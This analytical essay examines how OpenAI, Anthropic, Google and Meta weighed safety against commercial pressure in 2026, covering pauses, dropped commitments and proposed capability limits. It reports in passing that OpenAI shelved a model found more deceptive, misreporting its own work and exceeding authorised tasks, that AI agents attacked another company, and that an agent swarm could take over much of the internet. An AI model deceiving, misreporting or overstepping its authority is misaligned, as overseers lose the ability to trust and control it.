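On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

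This decision is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse to ship a nearly finished model, but weaker evidence of how much the company will give up for safety, partly because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI also kept working on Astra's underlying model, so it did not have to write off all its spending on training.

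OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The delay meant that customers got a new version at most seven weeks later than they otherwise would have. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The timing of the release may be a coincidence, but Anthropic's listing gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to let the delay run into December.

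OpenAI then released a version of GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT subscribers. It rated the model's hacking abilities Critical and its ability to help improve AI High, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. In August, the possibility of a Critical rating had been a reason to lock a model down, but by November OpenAI was selling models with that rating to the public. Its safeguards may have caught up, which is how the rules were supposed to work, or people may have got used to the rating, which is the kind of drift that Vaughan described at NASA. Outside tests of the safeguards on each new model could show which explanation is right.

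### The proposal of 30 November

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

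The proposal appeared a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's own delay, but OpenAI had already been preparing to make it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had proposed common limits and disclosed internal figures on OpenAI's progress, accepting that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. For a passage of N tokens, the log-perplexity is:

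L = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

Here p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% scores 0.92, and one that always gives it 50% scores 0.69. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects unknown new abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

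A limit in that range might soon matter. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

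The measure has two larger problems. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −90 for both. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the scores are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second model appears to be near the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely solve this.

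The other problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with other measurements.

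Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They had been more specific in May 2023, when they and Sutskever suggested an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they also wanted the public to decide the limits democratically.

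A shared limit could also serve OpenAI's interests, because a company that expects to reach the limit first can slow down without fear that a rival will overtake it. But rivals would catch up while the company waited, so a leader confident of staying ahead would have little reason to want a limit.

### What still binds OpenAI

Of OpenAI's promises, the ones it can't change alone are the most likely to hold when they become expensive:

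| Commitment | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI (2018) | OpenAI alone |
| Halt development at the Critical level until safeguards are in place (2025) | OpenAI's leadership and a board committee |
| Keep the nonprofit in control (2025) | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Never build superintelligence at the cost of human control (2026) | Nobody yet |
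| Pay for computing capacity | Suppliers, in court |

OpenAI decided to keep its nonprofit in control after discussions with the two attorneys general. In its October 2025 reorganisation, it also agreed that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a release. This agreement gives the committee more legal support than the safety framework does, but if staff and investors objected, the committee would still face the problem the board faced in 2023.

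The computing contracts are harder to get out of. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and said he expected annualised revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Some of these deals were plans that either side could still change. OpenAI can pay for the rest only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep funding it, which creates pressure against any delay.

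OpenAI's past spending on training is a sunk cost, and a short pause does not change what it still owes for computing capacity. In September it used some of that capacity to test its own defences. The contracts that Altman counted date from before the attack on Hugging Face. Any contracts OpenAI has signed since are decisions to continue.

### Which explanations fit

Escalation of commitment explains the pauses poorly. OpenAI received bad news in July and September, and both times it cut back the activity that had caused the news. Altman and Brockman helped found the company, so self-justification should have led them to defend the original course, but they proposed limits on it. The return to training after 11 days could still be called escalation, but one would have to show that the remaining risk outweighed the benefits.

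Legal and reputational pressure probably contributed in August, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and senators were asking questions. It is a less convincing explanation for September, because the second pause began five days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through internal tests. If OpenAI acted only when exposed, it would have had no reason to stop in either case, though after July it may have expected the public to find out eventually.

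OpenAI paused alone in August despite rivalry, which counts against the claim that no developer can stop unless the others do. Rivalry may explain why the pauses were so short. They lasted two weeks, 11 days and at most seven weeks, all of which would fit within a lead of a few months. In the race models, a leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI has not said how large it was.

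Persistence after success best fits OpenAI's decisions over the whole period. Since GPT-2, OpenAI has released models, learned from the results and used the proceeds to build the next one. In 2026 it responded to particular failures by tightening its networks, adding monitoring and making its agents better behaved, but it did not change this plan. It had learned from releases mostly about what customers might do with a model, whereas the 2026 accidents happened during testing and training. Its August statement about internal risks suggests that OpenAI has recognised this change.

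There are also signs that the evidence changed OpenAI's mind. It published figures that help its competitors, and it tested its own defences by attacking them before restarting. But Axios reported that New York politician Alex Bores had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki, meanwhile, was calling for safety rules enforced by auditors or governments. Some of that lobbying may predate the attack. If it continues, it would suggest that OpenAI's views on risk have changed more than its willingness to accept outside enforcement.

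The release of Astra is the hardest decision to classify. OpenAI's leaders must have known about the general danger, given what Pachocki wrote three days later. They may have judged correctly that this model was safe enough, in which case the release was a sound choice. Or they may have accepted a risk that would fall mostly on other people, in which case understanding the danger better would not have stopped them.

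## Anthropic: decisions from 2021 to 2026

A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's closest competitors. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause earlier that year, and had delayed its next model by the time of the listing.

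### The case for building what one fears

Before starting Anthropic, its founders had helped speed up the technology that worried them. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical account of the company, Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several future co-founders worked on them with him.

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it. Since several companies can build it, he says, a careful one can lower the risk for everyone by publishing safety methods that others adopt, making responsible practices normal, and telling the public what it learns about the risks. He calls this the "race to the top."

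Amodei argues that a company can do good even in second place, by changing how its rivals behave. This differs from the argument that someone less careful would otherwise lead, which justifies a careful company only while it is ahead. He thinks a company has more influence when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

His case therefore depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the industry's risk of disaster would be 20% without Anthropic. If Anthropic's example cuts that risk by a quarter, it falls to 15%. But if competition from Anthropic also leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises the risk by a third, it goes back up to 20%.

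### The first Claude and the frontier

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it. The company later said it had preferred to use the model for safety research, and began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei has also said he worried about setting off a race.

The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Anthropic probably lost a large commercial advantage by holding Claude back, but few people in the summer of 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular. The decision shows that the founders were willing to give up a possible lead, but they may not have known how much it was worth.

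Whether Anthropic also promised to stay behind the frontier is disputed. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, recalled Amodei telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic's public statements were narrower. In 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. In the same year, according to a pitch deck obtained by TechCrunch, it told potential investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best systems of the time, which would be hard to do while staying behind the frontier.

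The forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent?* treats the commitment as real and says it ended with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The post notes that Elon Musk founded xAI before Anthropic had released any model, so Anthropic's products cannot have prompted its founding. But it also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic must have intensified the race at least somewhat. Without a written promise, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke its word or an investor misunderstood a plan.

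### The promise to pause

Anthropic put its next promise in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework of its kind, and it worked like this:

1. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the systems of that time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk.
2. It tested new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices to make biological weapons.
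3. A model that reached a higher level needed stronger safeguards.
4. If the company's models outran its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

Investors then valued Anthropic at around $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

The company changed another part of the policy before it changed the commitment to pause. It had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would understand the next level of danger before getting close to it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy no longer contained this promise. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy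 did not include the detailed "warning sign" tests that the original had called for.

Karnofsky (2024) offers a reasonable defence of such changes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. Waiting for a rigorous policy could take decades. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

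However, frequent revisions alone don't show whether Anthropic was learning or backsliding. If it were only learning, some revisions would probably tighten the rules and others loosen them, whether or not a rule was about to become hard to follow. Loosening a rule shortly before it would apply is more suspicious. The ASL-4 change came about seven months before Opus 4, too long a gap to show that Anthropic made it for that model.

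### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. The new version relies on a published, nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports, which outside experts review in some cases. It also lists some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month.

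Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies carried on. The newsletter Memorandum objected that everyone in an arms race reasons this way. Kaplan could still be right about his rivals, but when each company refuses to stop for this reason, it gives the others more evidence that stopping would be useless.

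His argument also leaves out the promise's possible effect on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company that wants to stop needs some confidence that its rival will stop too. An unconditional promise could have given rivals that confidence, though a sensible rival would not have relied on it much, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time.

According to Memorandum, Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and saw a material risk of catastrophe. In a close race, this condition can fail when a pause is most needed. If three companies with the same rule are level, none of them is the leader, so none has to pause, however dangerous the models are. OpenAI's promise to stop and help a careful rival applies only when OpenAI is behind, so if OpenAI and Anthropic were level, neither would have to stop.

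In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. To Vima reported that they proposed a global agreement and a way to verify that competitors were keeping to it. Anthropic would pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one developer would always refuse. That claim is too strong if governments can compel the last developer to pause. In July, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed an open letter by AI employees that called for tools to pace development and that Amodei, Clark and Kaplan had signed.

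### From $1 billion a year to $81 billion

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion in early 2025. By 31 October 2026 it had reached $81 billion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026).

| When | Decision | Anthropic's business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Holds back the first Claude | No product on sale |
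| September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | Valuation of about $4 billion |
| May 2025 | Releases its first ASL-3 model | Annualised revenue of about $3 billion |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise | Valuation of $380 billion |
| February to June 2026 | Holds back Mythos | Valuation of $965 billion in May |
| July and August 2026 | Pauses hacking tests and some training | $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year |
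| By late October 2026 | Delays its next pretraining run | Annualised revenue of about $80 billion; preparing to list |

New models drive this growth. In one recent quarter, more than 80% of revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a new model were late, Anthropic would keep some of that revenue because many customers would go on using the old one, but it would have to sell an ageing model against newer rivals. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

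The company also owes about $450 billion for computing capacity over the next seven to ten years, according to a figure Mowshowitz quotes, and it can't cancel most of this. Contracts that it can still cancel or has only planned would bring the total close to $900 billion. These obligations make it dangerous for Anthropic to stop growing for long, though a short delay does not increase them.

However, a shortage of money cannot explain a decision by Anthropic not to wait a few weeks. The company had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. If the $450 billion in payments falls due evenly, those holdings would cover two to three years of payments without any sales. The listing brought in another $81 billion.

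### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic began to hold back its most capable model, Mythos, in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. It announced the model in April, said it was too dangerous for the public, and gave access only to a limited group of organisations. It released the model more widely in June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

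The four-month hold on Mythos is better evidence of restraint than a short delay would be, because Anthropic had a finished product that customers wanted. The hold also fits the race models, in which the larger a company's lead, the more careful it can be. But Anthropic could still use Mythos internally during the hold, so it gave up more in sales than in research. An unauthorised group also got around the restriction on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access to the model.

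### The summer pauses and the September essay

After finding its test breaches, Anthropic paused its hacking tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, but continued other training. It later disclosed both pauses to investors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, and that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. People respond this way when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and Amodei did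 so even though the accident was at another company.

METR's evaluators later found some support for his first reason. They worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as Tech Trenches notes.

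The essay committed Anthropic to much less than its title suggests. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China, but Anthropic promised to carry out only the first by itself. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October that the company would not pace development alone. In his reading, its core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. So Anthropic was asking the industry to limit the process it was telling investors it depended on.

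### The November essay

In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced steps that did not depend on anyone else:

- Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.
- It held back some newer models from general release until it could better detect and prevent misuse, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run its models.
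- It introduced its 14-day wait, which applies only to models that advance the frontier.

The second group of staff is about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but a larger share of those who can build a model. The Indian Express reported that in a sample week in July, Anthropic used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety. Repeating that measurement in 2027 could show whether the company's priorities had changed as well as its staffing.

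The 14-day wait would slow research only slightly. If Anthropic trained a frontier-advancing model every 90 days, its capability researchers could use the newest one for 76 of those days. With the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends as a minimum for the industry, they could use it for only 30 days, and with a 90-day wait they would always be one model behind. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment. It is too short to do much against runaway self-improvement, but it could show whether a company can follow such a rule.

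### Can anyone verify the delay?

No outsider can check the original start date, as Tech Trenches objected. Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research.

The prospectus is still the best evidence that the delay was not meant to impress the public. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, and Anthropic presented the delay there as a risk to investors, warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

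But the prospectus supports less than Amodei claims in the essay. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. In the essay, Amodei added better alignment as a second reason. Protecting the weights keeps dangerous models away from criminals and hostile governments, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a company that cared only about profit might delay to do it. The legal penalties therefore support the security reason more than the alignment one.

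Other people could expose a false claim. In the comments under StanislavKrym's post, Jacob Young expected someone inside the company to blow the whistle, and Afterimage thought Anthropic would be giving up trust for very little gain. METR's evaluators were at the company before the original start date and could have checked the claim if Anthropic had shown them its training schedule. These are reasons to think lying would be risky, but they don't help much with the harder question of whether the six weeks made the next model safer.

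### Products that arrived on time

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before it went public. Tech Trenches concludes that everything that earned money that quarter came out on schedule and that the only delay was to a training run that nobody can see.

Those releases can't show whether the delay was real, because Anthropic must have pretrained its autumn models months earlier. Delaying a run from November to January will affect sales in 2027. Amodei expects Anthropic's ongoing smaller projects to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

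The criticism is more damaging to the September essay, because Anthropic released a better model the same month Amodei called for slower progress. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* pointed out that the launch followed OpenAI's release of Astra. Amodei can answer that he never proposed stopping, but in that case the essay changed nothing that customers or rivals could notice that month.

Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings tend to come close to its launches and fundraising, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. If a company has 12 launches or financing events at random times in a year, any given day has about a 50% chance of falling within ten days of one, so a few matches are weak evidence of planning.

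### Why the share price rose

Anthropic's shares rose 8% on the day of the second essay, according to Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, but this does not show that the delay cost nothing. Investors had known about the delay since 26 October, so the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares should already have reflected it. On 30 November, they learned mainly about the other steps.

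Even if the delay had been a complete surprise, its effect on the share price might have been hard to detect. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discount future profits by 10% a year, the shares should lose about 1.1% of their value. On their first day of trading, they had fallen 13% between the opening and the close. The loss would be much greater if a rival used the six weeks to take Anthropic's customers permanently, but nobody could tell from one day's trading whether that would happen.

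Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei's fears come second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Going public did give Anthropic more cash to survive a delay. The founders also kept 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, so other shareholders can't easily force them to speed up. But the founders have much the same financial interests as those shareholders. The seven founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), so a 1% fall in the shares would cost them about $1.5 billion between them on paper.

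### Does success confirm the race to the top?

As part of his evidence for the race to the top, Amodei describes asking candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Other developers also published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators.

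Mowshowitz points out that a candidate might praise a safety practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of how important the practice is. His larger objection is that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standards it is pulling them towards are still far too low. He adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised.

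Other critics of Anthropic come from opposite sides of the AI safety debate. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accuses the company of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. In the same article, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira says that by building AI, Anthropic makes it look acceptable for anyone to build it. Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere. If they are, Sacks is wrong about their motives, but Shapira's criticism still applies, because a sincere company can make a dangerous project look respectable.

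Amodei has also linked Anthropic's sales to its mission. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so building safe AI leads to commercial success. If he is right, each record quarter is a sign that the strategy works. But customers may buy Claude mainly because it writes good code. Suppose someone considers both explanations equally likely, and expects rapid growth with 90% probability if safety drives sales and 80% if coding ability does. After seeing rapid growth, she should raise her belief in the first explanation only from 50% to 53%.

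The third quarter of 2026 was a slightly better test. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 145% growth in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to Anthropic models that customers disliked and to a strong new model from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right, sales depended heavily on how capable Claude was compared with its rivals. Customers may still prefer safe models, but revenue would be a poor measure of that preference.

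Anthropic's belief that it has more influence from the front can support training the next model whether the company is ahead or behind. When it leads, its sales are evidence that a careful company can win, and when it falls behind, it has a reason to catch up. To make the belief testable, Anthropic would have to say in advance what would count against it, such as rivals refusing to adopt a particular safeguard within two years.

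The promise to pause was close to such a test. After Anthropic set the example, other companies wrote conditions for halting into their own frameworks. But two and a half years later, Kaplan said the reason to drop the promise was that competitors were "blazing ahead". So in his judgement, the race to the top had spread these frameworks but had not made it safe for one company to stop.

### A dropped promise and a delay in the same year

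Anthropic was more willing to slow down in the autumn of 2026 than in February, even though it was earning far more. The safety evidence had changed in between, since Anthropic had found its own breaches, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and AI was visibly speeding up AI research. Anthropic's leaders responded to this evidence despite strong sales, so success does not simply make developers carry on.

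RogerDearnaley noted that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn, and he suspected that Chinese developers were falling behind. A six-week delay leaves a developer less far behind when its competitors have also lost time, so Kaplan's objection to stopping alone would have had less force than in February.

Anthropic also had more control over the delay than over the promise it dropped. The promise could have required it to stop at an inconvenient moment and for an unlimited time, while the company chose the delay's date, its length and the standard it had to meet. With $131 billion in hand, Anthropic could easily afford six weeks, but an open-ended pause might have made it lose its place at the frontier, which was worth far more in 2026 than when the whole company was worth $4 billion. Success may therefore make a developer more willing to accept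 small sacrifices that it controls, but less willing to keep a rule that could require a large one. Anthropic did both in February, when it dropped the promise and began to hold back Mythos.

Anthropic is only one company, and investors' estimates of its value had fallen from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion in autumn 2026, when it published the prospectus. But slower growth would normally push a company to launch its next model sooner, so it is unlikely to explain the delay.

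The pattern of persistence after success fits Anthropic's strategy better than it fits the company's safety margins. Since 2023 Anthropic has aimed to stay at the frontier and use that position to influence others, and it has planned every delay to fit that aim. Amodei has said that he will extend the latest delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Extending it after a rival had launched a better model would be the biggest sacrifice Anthropic has yet made for safety.

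## Google, Meta and xAI: developers that kept or raised their pace

While OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses and delays in the autumn of 2026, Google, Meta and xAI released new models. All three had recently trailed the two leaders. If companies speed up when they are behind and slow down when they are ahead, a developer's position in the race may explain its behavior better than its past success does.

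Google and Meta earned enormous profits from advertising even in years when they were behind in AI and their models disappointed.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on it, left that year, partly because Google would not release their chatbot, and founded Character.AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's leaders told employees that false answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot might replace the search results that carried its ads.

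Google soon became less cautious. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis.

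Google had probably learned little about its own models' faults in those few weeks, but it now had a rival whose product threatened its search engine. This favours Google's competitive position as the explanation. However, millions of people were using ChatGPT despite its errors, so Google also had new evidence that a chatbot's mistakes would do the company less harm than it had feared.

### Four Gemini models in seven weeks

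Google was near the front again in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Hassabis said at the time that AI was already bringing in money through Search, YouTube and Google's cloud business, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis*.

OpenAI and Anthropic then pulled ahead. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but Google never released it. According to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, said the company had taken a small step back and concentrated on faster, less powerful models. Google went more than ten months without a new flagship because it failed to release the one it had planned, though from outside the gap might look like deliberate pacing.

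In August Google replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to model delays and a series of senior departures. Shazeer, who had returned to Google in 2024, had left for OpenAI in June. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. In his first interview in the job, he said Google wanted to release an early version of Gemini 4 "as soon as possible".

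Google introduced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, around 1 October. It made the more powerful Carbon available to developers and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. By 18 November it had added Hydrogen and Neon, for a total of four models in about seven weeks.

That number overstates how fast Google's abilities were advancing. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes Carbon as the model for the hardest work and Hydrogen as the one for speed and efficiency. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon costs less per task than Carbon, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis called Neon's improvement over Carbon small.

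Google also reported that Neon passed 99.2% of the cases in its internal test of agent honesty, failing about one in 125. OpenAI had just cancelled a model partly for misreporting its own work. Judging whether Google's test could have stopped Neon in the same way requires knowing what score Google had decided in advance was too low.

### Hassabis's proposal and who runs Google's AI

Hassabis had called for restraint before these releases. In July 2026, while he still ran Google DeepMind, he proposed an American standards body for frontier AI with federal oversight, modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* sets out how it would work:

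1. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as a frontier model.
2. Developers of such models would share them with the body 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body would test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

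Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* describes a plan under which developers could coordinate a slowdown if tests revealed major risks. Hassabis pointed to this plan when he supported Dario Amodei's 12 September call for pacing. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

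Hassabis could sincerely favour pacing while other people at Google decided how fast to go, because he had given up daily control of Google DeepMind on 5 August to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, according to Engadget's *Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Google did not disclose its test breaches until 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

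The releases would not necessarily have broken Hassabis's own 30-day review rule. To launch Neon on 18 November, Google would have had to submit it by 19 October, three weeks before Carbon came out. If both models were ready in time, the review body could have tested them in parallel. The review delays each launch but does not limit how many models a company can launch. It also does not address accidents during a developer's own tests, which is when Google's breaches happened.

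Hassabis may have changed his views because of the evidence. In November 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, but in August 2026 he wrote that he felt it was "close at hand", according to ETV Bharat's *Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Google had also fallen behind in those nine months, and a trailing company gains if its rivals wait. Both would give him reason to support a slowdown, so his support alone doesn't show which mattered more.

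### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Many developers found it worse than Meta's published scores suggested, and critics objected that Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular ranking. In June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Mark Zuckerberg put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then planned $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 101% from the year before, according to *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026).

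Doubling the budget after a failure looks like escalation of commitment, and Zuckerberg was responsible for the original strategy, as Staw's participants were for theirs. But he also replaced the people in charge, which fits performance feedback theory, in which companies make changes when results fall below their aspirations. Calling the spending escalation would require evidence that it exceeded what Meta could reasonably expect to gain. The later success of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, doesn't settle whether the spending was reasonable, because a poor decision can still turn out well.

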